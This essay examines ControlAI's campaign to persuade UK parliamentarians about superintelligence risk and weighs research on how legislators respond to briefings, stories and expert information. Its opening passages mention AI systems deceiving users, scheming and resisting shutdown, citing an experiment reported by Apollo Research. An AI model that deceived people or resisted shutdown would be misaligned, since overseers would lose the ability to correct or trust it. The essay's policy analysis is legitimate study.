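The phrase "grown, not built" gives most of the explanation by contrasting a trained AI with ordinary software, which engineers write line by line. Inspecting the trained system reveals little about how it works. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI deceives its users or resists being switched off, no engineer has programmed it to do so. The phrase corrects this misunderstanding in three words. It also avoids the main problem with the paperclip story, which is that it leads people to blame a badly worded instruction.

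Saying that AI is "grown" supports only part of the argument, though. Farmers don't understand every gene in the wheat they grow, but that doesn't make wheat dangerous. To see why AI might be, a listener also needs to know why a capable system with the wrong goals would seek power and why people might fail to stop it. García Martínez comes close to explaining the first when she says that an AI needn't be conscious or evil to scheme. It may work out that doing what its developers intended isn't the best way to reach its own long-term goals. But this assumes that the AI has long-term goals of its own, which many sceptics doubt.

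She supports the phrase with a podcast remark by Dario Amodei that "maybe" people now understand 3% of how AI systems work. No one has measured this, and the figure is only a vivid way of saying "very little".

For evidence of scheming, she uses a 2024 paper by the testing organisation Apollo Research, a two-minute video about it, and a Times article headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". The headline leaves out that the attempt happened in an experiment.

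The comparison with other industries is the only part of the pitch that García Martínez writes out as premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors have to meet strict safety standards.
3. Therefore AI should have to meet strict safety standards too.

She also says that critics could attack it by arguing that the standards elsewhere are excessive or that AI isn't similar enough. Listeners can therefore check this step, which they can't do with most popular versions of the case for AI risk. The first premise is the weak point, because engineers can test whether a bridge will hold several times its expected load, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

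In a YouGov survey for ControlAI, 87% of the British public supported requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Such polls give politicians a reason to act, but they are not evidence that the danger is real.

### An argument the listener can repeat

García Martínez's central rule is that parliamentarians must be able to explain the argument to colleagues and constituents in their own words. They can't defend their signature by saying that some nice people made a compelling case. So she leaves out details that would persuade them in the meeting but that they would forget by the following week, and she replaces jargon such as "frontier systems" with plain descriptions.

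In her later account, she words the rule as "Don't make arguments others can't repeat" and gives a second reason for it: a campaigner who tells Conservatives one thing and Labour another will lose the trust of both when they compare notes. She noticed little difference between the parties anyway. A legislator's background in computing, or a child who worked in technology, affected the conversation more.

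The rule favours simplifications that people can restate, but repeating a slogan is much easier than applying it to a new case. Someone who has memorised "grown, not built" may still be unable to tell a constituent whether the same worry applies to the AI that reads X-rays.

Conversation can expose a premise that the listener has never stated, which a book or graph cannot do. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if an AI posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it, since "that is what boards are for". She suggests asking in reply whether boards always prevent harm. Someone with the same belief could read all of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without anyone discovering that they held it. Conversations with staff are especially useful for this, because staff ask more questions than parliamentarians and are franker about what they haven't understood.

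### What 125 signatures measure

At the end of a briefing, ControlAI asks parliamentarians to support a statement publicly. Early on, staff and MPs warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three lawmakers who had met García Martínez had signed. Support grew slowly to about 40 or 50 names, then faster as supporters introduced their colleagues. It had passed 100 by February 2026.

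In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

They report that about 48.5% of politicians who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. That is higher than the earlier rate of one in three, perhaps because the pitch had improved or because the early signatories reassured later ones. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. Even if every meeting was a first briefing for someone who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% rate would account for only about 78 signatures. So about a third or more of the 125 signatories must have signed without hearing the pitch first, for example by email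 or before a meeting began.

García Martínez calls a public stance a "tangible, verifiable signal" that politicians understand the issue and care about it. Signing is good evidence that they care at least enough to accept some political risk, and it was stronger evidence when only ten had signed. But she also reports that MPs found it easier to join once they saw trusted colleagues involved. People who sign for that reason may know no more about AI than before, so signing is poor evidence of understanding.

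Several supporters have since spoken about superintelligence in parliamentary debates. A better test would be to count, from the official record, how many of them gave a reason for the danger and how many only cited the experts.

According to the forum assessment, ControlAI recruited parliamentarians about as fast as any of eight other British campaigns, and with few staff. The table compares it with the two most relevant campaigns. The last column counts only MPs. For ControlAI, it assumes that half of the 93 Westminster supporters are MPs, since the assessment reports an almost equal split between the two houses.

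| Campaign | Period | Supporters | Supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 16 months | 125 | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 5.5 years | 246 | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour comes entirely from the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. Among MPs, who have to face voters, the two campaigns are level, and the People's Pledge was more than twice as fast. But both of the other campaigns had an easier start. Parliament had already adopted a net-zero target when Zero Hour began, and Boris Johnson joined the People's Pledge within ten days. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, so it is impressive that it matched an established climate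 campaign on such an unfamiliar subject.

However, most of the people ControlAI reached are not in government. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI that ministers held with the AI industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### From a priority to a prohibition

The statement that parliamentarians sign first notes that experts and executives called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it asks the government to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

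The second part goes well beyond the 2023 statement, because "would" doesn't allow for the signatories' very different estimates of the odds. The third part is milder than it may appear, since it only holds the government to an earlier promise, and a politician could sign for that reason alone.

ControlAI has since made a stronger demand. García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, conversations could turn to prohibiting superintelligence for the foreseeable future, on the grounds that it "cannot be developed safely or controllably". In December 2025, MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles. The following month, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium.

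The analogy with bridges and aircraft helps explain how a request for regulation can become a request for a ban. If companies must prove that a product is safe before building it, and nobody knows how to prove this for superintelligence, the rule bans superintelligence until someone does. A politician who agreed to the rule because it sounded like ordinary product safety might not have noticed this consequence. The argument holds only if no adequate proof is available, and an AI company would dispute that premise.

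The 125 signatures should not be counted as votes for a prohibition. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement but not the 2025 call for a ban, and some parliamentarians may hold the same view. The phrase "for the foreseeable future" at least leaves room for better methods later, which the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not.

The most concrete proposal so far is an emergency shutdown power, rather than general regulation or a ban. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, tabled an amendment to a government cyber security bill, with help from ControlAI and the backing of 11 MPs from three parties. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale harm to human life. The Commons had not considered it by early May. The amendment is easier to support than a ban because someone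 who thinks superintelligence is decades away can still want ministers to have a shutdown power.

García Martínez learned to offer such steps early. One parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Legislators may have no reason to remember even an accurate argument if it ends with a problem that nobody in the room can solve.

### Stories and fact sheets for 7,300 offices

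ControlAI had no comparison group, so it can't tell how many of its supporters would have signed after a different pitch. The American political scientists Schiff and Schiff had one in the experiment they report in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). In late 2021 they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices an invitation to an online seminar about AI policy.

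Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned one of six emails to each office. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and some, as a control, only gave background on the think tank. Each type had one version about economic and technological competition and another about ethics. The stories' subjects included the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. The researchers then recorded whether anyone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it.

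Stories raised engagement by 34% relative to the control emails, and expert information raised it by 28%. If 5% of offices had responded to the control email, 6.7% would have responded to a story and 6.4% to expert information. The gap is small enough that Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, regardless of party. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, reports a Penn State study whose results also favour stories, for researchers writing about complex subjects such as substance use.

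The random assignment makes this good evidence about what gets attention. But a click doesn't show whether a legislator or an assistant opened the link, whether they read to the end, or whether they believed any of it. Someone might click on a story because it seems outrageous. In an article for the London School of Economics, Schiff and Schiff describe stories as "at least as persuasive" as expert information and suggest that stories help legislators learn about an issue quickly. These claims go beyond the experiment, which measured neither persuasion nor learning.

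None of the emails concerned extinction. A story about a wrongful arrest can name a real victim, which is enough to show that this can happen. The events in stories about superintelligence, such as AI 2027, are invented, and the experiment can't show whether legislators would respond to these stories in the same way.

Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more with the emails, though poorly resourced ones probably need the help most. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI also engaged more, which suggests legislators may be easiest to reach before their legislature has taken a position.

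### Fifteen minutes on real bills

Adam Zelizer went further and measured what legislators did after a briefing. As a graduate student, he persuaded the veterans' caucus of a southern American state, a group of legislators from both parties, to take him on as an unpaid intern, and he began the research in early 2015. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes how he prepared briefings on 16 real bills about veterans and gave each of 76 legislators briefings on four of them, chosen at random. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' scholarships. For each bill, he explained the problem, the cost and the proposed change in the law, and he told legislators that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of the bills.

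He then counted how often legislators cosponsored a bill. They did so in 74 of 912 cases (8.1%) without a briefing and 41 of 304 cases (13.5%) with one. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he says the effort consisted of a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion for all four bills, and that it persuaded roughly one of every 20 legislators he spoke to.

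One of the bills contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings criticised it. Of the legislators Zelizer hadn't briefed on that bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Both shares were about 16 percentage points lower among those who had been briefed. If legislators had only been responding to the attention, or doing a favour for a friendly intern, their support should have risen. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that legislators took in what a briefing said. But it concerns a single bill that Zelizer picked out afterwards, and the cosponsorship result could easily be chance.

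The briefings worked best on legislators who already tended to support a bill's sponsor, and had little effect on the others. The Westminster politicians who accepted a meeting about AI risk and then signed may likewise have been inclined to agree from the start.

Legislators in that state shared offices in pairs, and for every five whom a briefing persuaded directly, about three more followed an office mate. Zelizer warns that colleagues would probably have less influence on a contested or well-known issue. If legislators influence each other on AI risk as they did on the veterans' bills, we would expect ControlAI to gain names faster after the first 40 or 50, even if its explanation had not improved.

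A follow-up study is less encouraging for campaigners. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report a 2016 experiment in the same legislature, where a member of the legislature's staff and an outside advocate gave legislators the same information in face-to-face meetings. The advocate was himself a disabled veteran with strong connections there. The staff member's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for which bills each messenger covered, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. Three further experiments, in which professional lobbyists sent legislators information by email or post, also found no effect.

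The face-to-face experiment could have missed a modest effect because each messenger covered fewer than 30 legislators. Still, ControlAI is in the same position as the experiment's advocate. Its results may look better because it asked people directly for a signature and mostly met people willing to listen. Starting with the names of Hinton and Bengio may also have helped by adding credibility that an outside advocate lacks.

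### Extinction or jobs

The Westminster results seem to contradict the finding in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is the worst message for mobilising people. Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for this finding. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic. And they engage most easily with things they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an event that has never happened to anyone. The researchers advise talking about jobs and children, so that AI becomes a political issue and voters demand rules that also reduce the larger risks.

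The supporting test showed participants four messages at a time, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times. This method ranks messages well, but it can't show that any of them fails, because someone willing to sign a petition about all six themes would still have to put one of them last. The test also measured people's preferences rather than actions such as writing to a politician.

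Legislators differ from the public in ways that might matter. Taking positions on remote dangers is part of their job, and signing is politically safer for them once a colleague has signed. But they don't seem to reason better. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, which tested what legislators knew, found that they largely resembled the public in how they learned and reasoned. Their beliefs about what policies cost were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate when they received expert analysis.

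But the two cases differ in more than their audience. Trippenbach's participants read a short message, while parliamentarians had 45 minutes and could ask questions. The participants had to choose between extinction and jobs, but ControlAI asked for a yes or no to a single statement. The parliamentarians who were briefed had also chosen to take a meeting, while the test used a broad sample of the public. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no one has tested the same messages in the same format on both groups.

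The two results can also both be right, because they concern different goals. ControlAI could succeed by persuading about a hundred people, even if most of Parliament ignored it, while a mass movement needs many more. ControlAI's experience with the public is consistent with this. According to lgonza, its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians and journalists, which shows that some people act on a message about extinction, but those emails led directly to only about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures.

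Pressure over jobs and children might not produce the policies that Trippenbach and colleagues want. A government could respond to worried parents with age limits for chatbots, and to worried workers with retraining, without doing anything about the development of superintelligence. A voter who had heard only about jobs would have no reason to complain. Concrete harms are easier to understand, but an appeal to them is partly a different argument, with different premises and remedies.

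García Martínez objects on grounds of honesty, writing that campaigners who believe humanity faces extinction help nobody by hiding it. But they could be open about that belief and still mention jobs. She also acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to question whether existing laws were adequate and to seek a deeper understanding of AI. Concrete harms therefore also helped to win attention at Westminster, so the signatures don't show how persuasive the extinction message was on its own.

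### In congressional offices

Accounts from Washington suggest that many offices start from even less knowledge. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, the advocate met people in at least five congressional offices who were surprised to learn that whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. One member of the House of Representatives didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model reaches its answers. The director of a local office asked for help explaining what a data centre is. These are a campaigner's anecdotes, chosen to show that more campaigners are needed, but they agree with what García Martínez found in Britain. ControlAI has since briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee.

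In April 2026, members of Congress raised both everyday harms and extinction at a House subcommittee roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes members discussing pornographic fakes, energy use and federal workers who might be giving sensitive data to chatbots. Then Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel thought that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety.

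Crane asked a good question, but Atkinson answered with a conclusion and a policy and left out the reasoning that connects them. Members who heard him would know what one expert thinks but not which premise he rejects.

### Making a distant risk personal

If warnings about extinction fail to move people because it feels remote, a story about how a risk would affect their own lives might work better. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tested this idea in *The As-If Machine* (2026) with two experiments, one on cuts to science funding and the other on cyberattacks against satellites. Some participants gave an AI system details about themselves, then spent six or seven minutes writing a story with it about how the event would affect them. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

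Compared with the expert's story, the personal stories made both risks feel closer, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding (1,007 participants) and 0.38 for satellites (894 participants). If the scores follow a bell curve, that moves a participant from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile.

The effect on policy opinions varied more by topic. The gain over the expert's story was 0.54 standard deviations for satellites and 0.16 for science funding, where there was also no clear gain over writing about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firm views on science funding but few on satellites. Most people, including most legislators, probably have few firm views on superintelligence either, but that may change as it becomes a party issue.

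Participants' complaints are as useful as the averages. In the science experiment, the AI's scenario included a 14-month wait to see a specialist. That detail helped some people picture the consequences, but others rejected it as implausibly long. One participant in the satellite experiment called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and a story about human extinction would face that objection more often. It also couldn't describe people's lives afterwards, and that description made the satellite story vivid.

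Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. In the satellite experiment, about one in six substantive complaints were that the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how better security could have prevented it. For a legislator, those explanations are the most important part. The experiments tested members of the public immediately after they finished writing, and nobody has yet tried the method with politicians or on AI risk.
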